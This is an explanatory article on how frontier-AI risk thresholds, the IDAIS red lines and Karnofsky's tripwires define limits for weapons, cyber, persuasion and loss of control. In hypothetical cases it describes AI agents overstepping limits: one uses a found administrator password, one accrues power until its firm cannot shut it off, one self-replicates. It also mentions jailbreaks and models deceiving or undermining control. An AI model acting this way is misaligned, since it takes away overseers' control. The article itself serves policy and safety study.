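# Intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI: how the main proposals define red lines in biology, cyber, persuasion and loss of control

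## What an intolerable risk threshold is

An intolerable risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which a company may not develop or release a general-purpose AI model unless it has first reduced the danger. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, and to set thresholds at which those risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). At the same summit, 27 nations pledged to develop shared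 thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The word "unless" means that a developer may still go ahead with a model that passes the threshold if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left once protective measures are working, stays below the limit. If no measures can keep the risk below the limit, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. A complete threshold therefore has to specify both how dangerous a model may become and how much protection would make up for that danger.

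Under the commitments, companies may define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or any other relevant risk factor. This allows almost any definition, but it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold, a requirement that would exclude many definitions if taken seriously. The companies also agreed to monitor how close a model is to a breach, explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. The commitments do not quantify "severe", and they leave each company to explain how far, if at all, outsiders take part in the assessment.

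Much of the later debate comes from the tension between these two demands. Everyone wants to limit harm, but nobody can observe it before it happens, so a company can only examine the model on its own servers.

### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to guide, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the set of models to which the thresholds apply changes as the most advanced models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed size or amount of training computation, and adds that the boundary shifts with the tools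 and permissions people give a model.

Today's AI models are computer programs that learn from data. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, while others make an open-weights release, which lets anyone download them. The developer cannot take back such a release, so it has to apply any risk threshold beforehand.

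A safeguard is a measure intended to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs and monitor users for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past these measures. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that simple modifications to a model can defeat its safeguards.

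An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how vulnerable it is or what effects it may have. Some evaluations are scored sets of questions. Others compare people who work on a task with the model's help to people who have only other resources, such as the internet. Uplift is how much better the group with the model performs.

Risk, in this literature, means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a yearly chance of one in a million that an accident kills 1,000 people comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year. Many regulators also set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many, but they disagree widely on what those limits should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a comparison of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. UK rules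 on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat one in a billion as unacceptable.

### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators and developers have three main quantities in which to state a limit for AI.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can measure this figure easily and forecast it before training starts.

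A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer that finds its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must introduce stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had reached such thresholds, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

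A risk threshold states the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limits such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. When they wrote, no AI company appeared to have clear limits of this kind.

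### The case for letting risk set the capability limit

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute and capability as proxies for risk. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is in turn a rough guide to the harm that may follow. Capability is the better proxy, but it leaves out how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold accounts for these factors. It also allows a regulator to treat different dangers consistently, since a given number of expected deaths means the same whether the cause is a cyberattack or a pathogen. Setting the threshold before estimating the risk gives a company less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

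Risk thresholds are difficult to apply because AI risks are hard to estimate. There is little data on AI incidents, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement, and rare events with very large impacts are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. Capability evaluations have faults too, but Koessler and colleagues consider their results much less uncertain than risk estimates. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

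The link between the two is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor or system could cause a given harm. Some invented figures show how the derivation would run. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a biological attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that a government allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that some attack succeeds. With *n* attackers, an added chance Δ*p* for each and a limit *L*, the condition is roughly

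*n* × Δ*p* ≤ *L*

so the model may add one in a million to each person's chance. The capability threshold then lies at the point where the model doubles an attacker's odds. A model that triples them is over the limit. If safeguards keep nine in ten of the attackers from using it, however, the added risk falls to 2 in 100,000 and the release could go ahead. Now suppose the real number of attackers is 1,000. The same limit allows the model to improve each person's odds by only a tenth.

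That last step is the weakest part of the scheme. The capability threshold depends on a guess about attackers that no evaluation of the model can check, so the uncertainty remains, but at an earlier stage. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They think risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them, and that a company may keep a capability threshold that the risk estimates count against if it has good reason to distrust the estimates. They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low estimates. The temptation is probably weaker when an estimate only helps to set a capability threshold than when a release depends directly on it, which seems a fair argument for using risk estimates indirectly.

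Capability thresholds set without estimating risk can be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) are more worried about what such thresholds miss. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold is not tied to a concrete scenario of harm, and that tests of a model's performance do not detect some risks at all, such as those to fundamental rights.

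*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that threshold definitions were still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based" two years after the Koessler paper. Its example is "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right concern, but nobody can enforce it consistently without a number. Two careful evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful, which makes it hard to meet the Seoul demand that a breach be assessable. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A few frameworks do include numbers. xAI and the coding company Magic, for instance, tie their thresholds to benchmark scores, but these still measure capability rather than risk.

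Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that might supply the missing figures. The first breaks a scenario into how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate how much a model with given benchmark scores would change each part. The second maps the causes of an attack, and the defences against it, as a network of linked probabilities and computes the chance that harm exceeds a set level. Both need expert guesses where data are thin, and researchers have not agreed on which method suits which kind of risk.

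### Which thresholds experts favour

The best evidence on professional opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The survey ran in September and October 2024, and 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society took part. They were asked to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The survey also asked about red lines, which it defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

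| There should be … | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| red lines | 1.01 |
| training compute thresholds | 0.28 |

The top three scores are too close to rank, and respondents agreed just as strongly (1.13) that there should be several types of threshold with different roles. Compute is the clear exception, as respondents thought it should not be used alone to judge a risk unacceptable (1.20), though they gave moderate support to using it to select models for closer scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this screening use, while everyone else leaned in favour.

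Respondents were lukewarm about the central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues. They wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (a score of 1.22), but using them to set capability thresholds scored only 0.56, and a strict rule against deploying any system over a risk threshold scored exactly zero. Schuett, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues attribute the zero mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates.

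Two other survey results bear on the Seoul arrangement. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), which goes beyond what the companies promised. They agreed least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are the right tool and may have made them seem desirable, so the differences between scores are more informative than their overall level.

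### The four main proposals

Since 2024, four proposals have defined these limits more precisely. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, issued the Beijing statement in March 2024. Its red lines are flat prohibitions on what an AI system may do, be able to do or enable others to do. Later that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed tripwires, which are capabilities that require strong, pre-agreed safeguards once a model has them. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, published in June 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveys the limits in company frameworks. These commonly set a capability threshold first, then test the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial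 Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, published by UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in February 2025, recommends thresholds with a margin of safety, graded by how much a model adds to the risk that existed without it.

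## Red lines in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the earliest and bluntest of the four proposals, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or Beijing statement. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Beijing statement came out of the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024.

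The IDAIS website lists 25 signatories. Besides the four conveners, they include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the philosopher Toby Ord and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting. Three signatories came from Chinese AI companies. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu AI, Tian Tian runs RealAI and Li Hang leads research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta is on the list, although those companies were then building some of the most capable models. The signatures do not bind any company or government. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

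The signatories write that cooperation between scientists and governments helped to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and they offer the red lines as a similar "international coordination mechanism". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from East and West together from 1957 and which he credits with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison suggests that rivals can agree to limit a technology while they compete over it, but it is less encouraging about enforcement. The test ban of 1963 covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Much of what the Beijing signatories want to forbid would happen inside a data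 centre, where it could also be hard to detect.

### The five lines and how to hold them

| Red line | What the signatories rule out | What the line forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | An ability |
| Power seeking | Actions by a system to increase its power and influence unduly | An action |
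| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially improves people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An effect on other people's abilities |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | An ability |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | An ability |

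The signatories say the list is not exhaustive, and they planned to extend it at later meetings. They want governments to start immediately by registering models and training runs above a certain level of compute or capability. Registration would let a government know which advanced systems exist within its borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading or running. National regulators would then align their requirements, an international audit would check them, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories also call for multilateral agreements with enforcement mechanisms, but loss of market access is the only penalty they describe.

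The signatories ask for methods that make each line testable before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross it. This means more red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and more automated evaluation with human oversight. They place the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A test shows only how a model behaved in the cases tried, while a proof would cover every case within its assumptions, and the signatories do not say when a test is enough. They also propose more conventional technical steps, including visiting researchers and conferences, and call on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

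### Abilities, actions and effects

Whether anyone could detect a breach depends on what the red line forbids. If it forbids an ability, such as self-replication, a test can reveal a breach. Suppose an evaluator gives a model agent tools on an isolated network, and the model copies its weights to another machine and starts the copy without approval. The model has shown the forbidden ability, although it has harmed nobody and may never do it again. Only the people running the test can observe this, and they work for the developer or an outside institute that the developer lets in. If the model fails to replicate, they learn less, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

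The word "able" also leaves unclear whether the line applies to the bare model or to the whole system as released. Suppose a company trains a model that could replicate, then adds safeguards that reliably stop it. The company has already crossed the line if it applies to the bare model, but not if it applies to the whole system, at least until someone gets past the safeguards. The Seoul commitments settle this with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", but the Beijing statement has no equivalent. For an open-weights release the difference largely disappears, since users can remove many of the safeguards.

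The power-seeking line forbids an action, so an observer can identify a breach just by knowing what the system did. If an agent gives itself administrator rights on a company's server, the server's access logs may record it, and the company using the agent could discover the breach before the developer does. Outside a test, however, the company would discover the breach only after it had happened. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which Russell and eight other members of a council on AI contributed, separates rules on a system's own behaviour from rules on how people use AI. One rule of the first kind is that an agent must not spy on people through webcams, even when doing so would help with a legitimate request. Penalties after the fact may be enough for human misuse, but where the harm is severe, *AI red lines* calls for rules on a system's behaviour to include design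 requirements before release.

Whether a model crosses the weapons red line depends on uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a user could do without it. A single worrying conversation cannot establish a breach, because the user might have managed just as well with a textbook. Measuring uplift requires a comparative trial, and the result would apply only to people with roughly the participants' skills. Russell and his co-authors concede in their World Economic Forum article that a ban on advising about such weapons is hard to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Uplift can also change while the model stays the same, for example falling if other sources begin to offer equally good help.

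### When a gain in power is undue

Power seeking is the hardest of the five lines to apply, because almost any useful agent has to acquire something. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD.AI blog, uses it as the example of a line that is hard to define. The post gives two unclear cases, a persuasive answer and an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless goal that the user set. It suggests that power seeking could be defined as any action that leaves the system much better able to achieve goals later.

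Two agents might each be asked to analyse a company's sales data. One has a budget of $500 and spends $400 of it renting extra processors for an afternoon. The other cannot open a database it needs, finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, and uses it to read a single table. Most people would say that only the second agent did something wrong. The suggested definition could give the opposite answer, because the extra processors may multiply what the first agent can do, at least during the rental, while access to one table may give the second very little.

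The definition fails here because it depends on the size of the gain, while "undue" seems to concern whether the system was entitled to it. A test of authorisation handles both cases because the company granted the budget but not the password. It also gives investigators something to look for. The rental appears on a bill, but use of the password, which is the worse conduct, may be harder to detect because the log entry may look like the administrator's own work.

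A definition based on authorisation would also miss some cases. An agent that manages a firm's purchasing could stay within its permissions and still, after a year, control so many accounts and processes that the firm could not switch it off without halting its business. An agent could also gain influence by persuading people, which requires no credentials. A workable definition would therefore probably have to cover both power that people never gave and power that they can no longer take back. The latter is much harder to test for before release, because it builds up over many permitted steps.

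The Beijing wording, "take actions to unduly increase", could also mean that a system crosses the red line only if it is trying to gain power. On that reading, the agent with the password might not have crossed it, since it acted only to finish its analysis. An evaluator would then have to establish why a model acted, which is difficult when even developers often cannot trace how a model reached a decision. The OECD.AI definition is better in this respect because it depends only on the result.

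The post's alternative, a list of special cases, looks more promising than a general definition. The examples in the World Economic Forum article support this approach, since they include breaking into computer systems and self-replication but no general ban on power seeking, even though Russell had signed the Beijing statement a year earlier. The agent with the password would probably fall under the rule on unauthorised access. The purchasing agent would fall under none of the nine examples, so a list made from the clear cases would leave out gradual power seeking.

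### From Oxford to London

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) includes the statement from the first meeting, in Oxford. It recommends clear red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies, if the system crossed them. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross them, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Oxford statement names no red lines. Five months later, the Beijing signatories named five but left out the mandatory shutdown. That omission matters for red lines based on a system's abilities, since the Oxford rule would have required a developer to shut down a model for failing a test, before it had done any damage. The rule also could not have been fully carried out for a model whose weights other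 people had already downloaded.

The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It also proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Authorities could therefore act before a model crosses a red line.

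The Venice signatories also lowered their expectations of testing, which they thought gave only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They asked for monitoring after release, automatic checks that shut a model down if it is run outside the conditions its safety case assumes, and research into ways for states to verify each other's claims. The two versions of the statement set different standards for the safety case. The text that Gardels printed requires developers to show transparently that the probability of harm is low, while the text in the AGORA archive calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Gardels's version also keeps the funding target of a third of AI research and development, where the archived one has "a significant fraction".

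In the hosts' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in drawing up policies. He gave no examples, and as one of the conveners he has an interest in the dialogues being seen as influential.

When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, identifies this as the main change from the earlier texts, which placed the danger mainly in the future. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable behavioral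 red lines". According to IDAIS, these red lines would cover actions that AI must never take, and an international body would coordinate standards and verification.

The word "behavioral" shifts the emphasis away from what a system is able to do, which is the subject of three of the five lines in the Beijing wording. The change may be partly practical. Once models have shown some ability to deceive, a ban on that ability is hard to maintain, but developers can still try to prevent the behaviour. The drawback is that a dangerous ability no longer counts as a breach by itself.

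The London meeting of April 2026, at the Royal Society, went further in the same direction, and its declaration contains no red lines. The signatories instead urged states to recognise the spread of AI capabilities for cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They expected attackers with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyber capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely because preparations had lagged. The full declaration is in Tsinghua University's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026; "Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society"), a Chinese news item with an English text.

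The London signatories propose cyber capability thresholds, set jointly by governments and developers, instead of a prohibition. A model that reached a threshold would be tested before release and delayed, though not necessarily permanently. For biology, they propose graded oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. Power seeking, replication and deception no longer appear, and loss of control appears only as a later risk, of which cyberattacks should be treated as a warning.

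The declaration is narrower than its predecessors but firmer in one respect. The signatories want the cyber thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and a government can order a delay and check that it is followed. A flat ban on the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses would have been hard to defend in April 2026, when the signatories wrote that frontier systems could do this in every major operating system and browser.

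### Vagueness and the case for agreeing first

Four of the five Beijing lines each depend on a word the signatories did not define. A system crosses them by increasing its power "unduly", helping substantially with weapons, causing serious financial losses or deceiving consistently. Company thresholds have the same problem with "meaningful uplift". The news site Futurism made a similar complaint about the Venice text, calling it "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about.

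Yi Zeng, who had signed the Beijing statement, made a more searching criticism with Guan and other colleagues in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They accept the statement as a first step but call its five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why these five belong together. They would start with an account of how AI could directly cause an existential catastrophe, judged by how much of humanity it affects, how badly and for how long, and derive the lines from that. Such a theory would help with doubtful cases. It might also shorten the list, since a cyberattack that causes only serious financial losses is far from threatening human survival.

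The reply is that agreement on principle has to come before measurement. Governments can hardly negotiate a test for something they have not agreed to forbid, and researchers have less reason to develop one. The OECD.AI post, written in support of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal to governments, describes how policymakers and experts could proceed. They would first mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little doubt remains. The two agents above would be easy cases to start with, and the purchasing agent would be a difficult one.

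Some of this work has been done. Concordia AI reports that it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in July 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, and that 18 models were tested against them in a companion report. The areas include cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, so the framework covers most of the Beijing list, but it has no area for power seeking.

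The OECD.AI article also compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low, even if it does not yet know how to build a plant that reliable. The comparison is a good answer to developers who object that they cannot prove compliance, but a poor defence of vague wording, because the nuclear regulator can give the operator a specific number to meet. The article itself says that a red line must be precise enough to test. It adds that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay behind such lines, and would then have to rethink their designs. A regulator who took this literally would have to block many existing models, which helps explain why governments find it easier to endorse the principle than the burden of proof.

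Agreeing on red lines first also works only if the tests are ready before the capabilities appear. David Manheim doubts that they will be. In *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam, or Already Over the Red Line* (2026), he argues that people tend to start arguing over definitions after a capability has appeared and the model is in use. He supports red lines with political force behind them, but thinks that every line people draw and then ignore weakens the next one. The record of the dialogues gives him some support. Neither the Venice nor the London text contains a test for any of the five Beijing lines, and by London the scientists were asking for delays and access controls to limit damage they already expected.

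In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that verification cannot take all the politics out of AI, and that where to place red lines remains a political question. In the case of power seeking, an evaluator can find out how much computing power an agent acquired and whether anyone authorised it, but people must still decide how much authority they should be willing to give such an agent.

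## Tripwires that trigger agreed safeguards

A developer may cross a tripwire if the agreed safeguards are ready, whereas the Beijing red lines make no such exception. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in two papers written as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The first explains if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if they are not. The second, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes which capabilities should count as X.

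### How an if-then commitment works

The primer works through one example, a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because once a model has crossed the tripwire, someone could already steal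 its weights.

People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still accept this arrangement. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. A company can also forecast when its models will reach a tripwire and hire security staff in time. Karnofsky restricts the approach to dangers that people can prevent in advance. For harm that builds up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react. Tripwires would therefore probably not cover an AI purchasing agent that slowly makes itself indispensable to a firm.

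Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weights model, so its developer cannot meet the condition on release, and the tripwire in effect becomes a red line against publishing the weights. The Carnegie Endowment primer leaves open whether that is justified. Karnofsky thinks open models have large benefits, and that some dangers may be serious enough to require tighter security for a closed model but not serious enough to warrant giving up open release.

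### Choosing the capabilities

In their early frameworks, companies listed dangerous capabilities with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky proposes five criteria. The first is a plausible threat model, meaning that an AI with the capability, if widely available without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. The second is that the safeguards may be hard to build. Easy safeguards need no elaborate advance commitment, because a developer can apply them as soon as a danger looks even slightly plausible. His examples of hard safeguards are refusals that jailbreaks cannot get around, security that stops thieves who have inside help, and a strong plan for preventing or detecting power seeking by the model.

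The third criterion is very high damage potential. Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion, or both. The damage has to remain high even after people react. For example, AI could be very useful for large-scale fraud, but banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before losses grew too large.

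Some illustrative percentages show how the two halves of the test relate. Suppose that nontrivial means 3% and substantial means 30%. The expected harm is then the same in both cases:

0.03 × $100 billion = 0.30 × $10 billion = $3 billion

Karnofsky's underlying principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected harm than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted:

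reduction in expected harm > cost of safeguards + cost of delay

Suppose, in the same example, that safeguards would remove nine-tenths of the $3 billion expected loss, saving $2.7 billion. If they cost $500 million to build and the delay costs another $2 billion, the commitment is worth making by a margin of $200 million. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster is 2% instead of 3%, the saving falls to $1.8 billion and the commitment costs more than it saves. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within one percentage point, so the test can rule out minor dangers but cannot settle close cases.

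The evaluation nonprofit METR suggests a lower bar in its template for company policies, where a catastrophic risk might be one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky states his test only in dollars, so applying it to a pandemic requires assigning a dollar value to lives. At an assumed $10 million per life, 1,000 deaths would equal $10 billion in damage, so the two definitions would be fairly close.

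The fourth criterion is that a tripwire's description should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. The fifth is that the capability might arrive relatively soon, though Karnofsky does not try to forecast dates. He mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and asks what would happen if many users could run copies of such an expert. He also assumes that the AI works as a remote employee would, so it can write code and use the internet but cannot recruit a spy in person. Where one capability would give early warning of several others, he lists only that one. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), he argues for preparing early because AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had, and many risks that have not yet appeared could emerge quickly.

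### Limit evals

Most tests of dangerous capabilities are much easier than the harmful task itself. A model that correctly answers biology exam questions may still be far from able to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest test of the capability that someone could in principle run and use for decisions within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

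The easier tests get their value from their relation to the limit eval:

has the dangerous capability → would pass the limit eval → would pass the easier test

If the easier test is a prerequisite, a model that fails it would probably fail the limit eval too, and so probably lacks the dangerous capability. Passing the easier test shows very little, since many harmless models could also pass. Passing the limit eval does not prove the capability either, because success in a controlled setting may not carry over to the outside world, but no harder practical test remains. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and apply the appropriate safeguards, even if they are burdensome.

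A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is more reassuring the harder the testers tried to make it succeed, so the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends giving skilled researchers time to get the best performance out of the model. Even they might get less out of it than a government with large resources and specialised staff, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Such a government may have little reason to try while the model is no better than its own experts, but more reason once the model can do something new or do the same work much more cheaply. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

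For these reasons, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards come into force when tests show that a model is near the tripwire. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, refines this proposal by using capabilities that come before the tripwire, which would make thresholds easier to apply.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

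This is a serious problem for limit evals. Karnofsky's rule covers models that fail an easy test and models that pass the hardest one, but Anthropic's models were in between. A test that someone could run "within a year or so" also looks too slow if developers replace their models more often than that. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, has warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them.

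### The six candidates and how Karnofsky chose them

Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires are:

- basic chemical and biological weapons production
- advanced chemical and biological weapons development
- generalised cyber operations
- vulnerability discovery and exploitation for cyberattacks
- persuasion
- AI research and development

Karnofsky's list of tripwires does not include power seeking or deception by name, though each has its own red line in the Beijing statement. He mentions several possible additions, including evasion of oversight, general planning and coordination, and automated research in fields such as robotics and surveillance.

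He began with four areas that covered nearly all the capabilities in earlier proposals: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI's ability to act or gain resources without people. He then drew up a list of threats from conversations with company teams working on tripwires, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and specialists who help design tests. With collaborators from other organisations, he roughly estimated the damage each credible threat could do with and without strict safeguards, and then wrote several drafts of the tripwires and limit evals.

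He says that this was not enough. None of the threat modelling had led to a detailed public report, and he does not answer the main counterarguments to each tripwire. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others, and he finds the harm from mass persuasion hard to express in money. Further analysis might shorten or lengthen the list. To improve the estimates, he suggests forecasting panels, studies of past disasters, and economic models like those used to put a price on carbon emissions. He also suggests having a human expert play a future AI and advise novices on a safe laboratory task, to measure how much such advice helps before any model can give it.

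### Objections and the first real test

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through his spouse, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not obvious how this would bias him. Treating delay as a drawback suits a company that wants to release models quickly, but several of his tripwires would require security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, which is a heavy burden. He offers no defence beyond the disclosure, although he wants the general public to have a say in which catastrophes justify burdensome safeguards. Readers can judge the five criteria on their merits, but they have less basis for judging the informal damage estimates, where a conflict of interest could do more harm.

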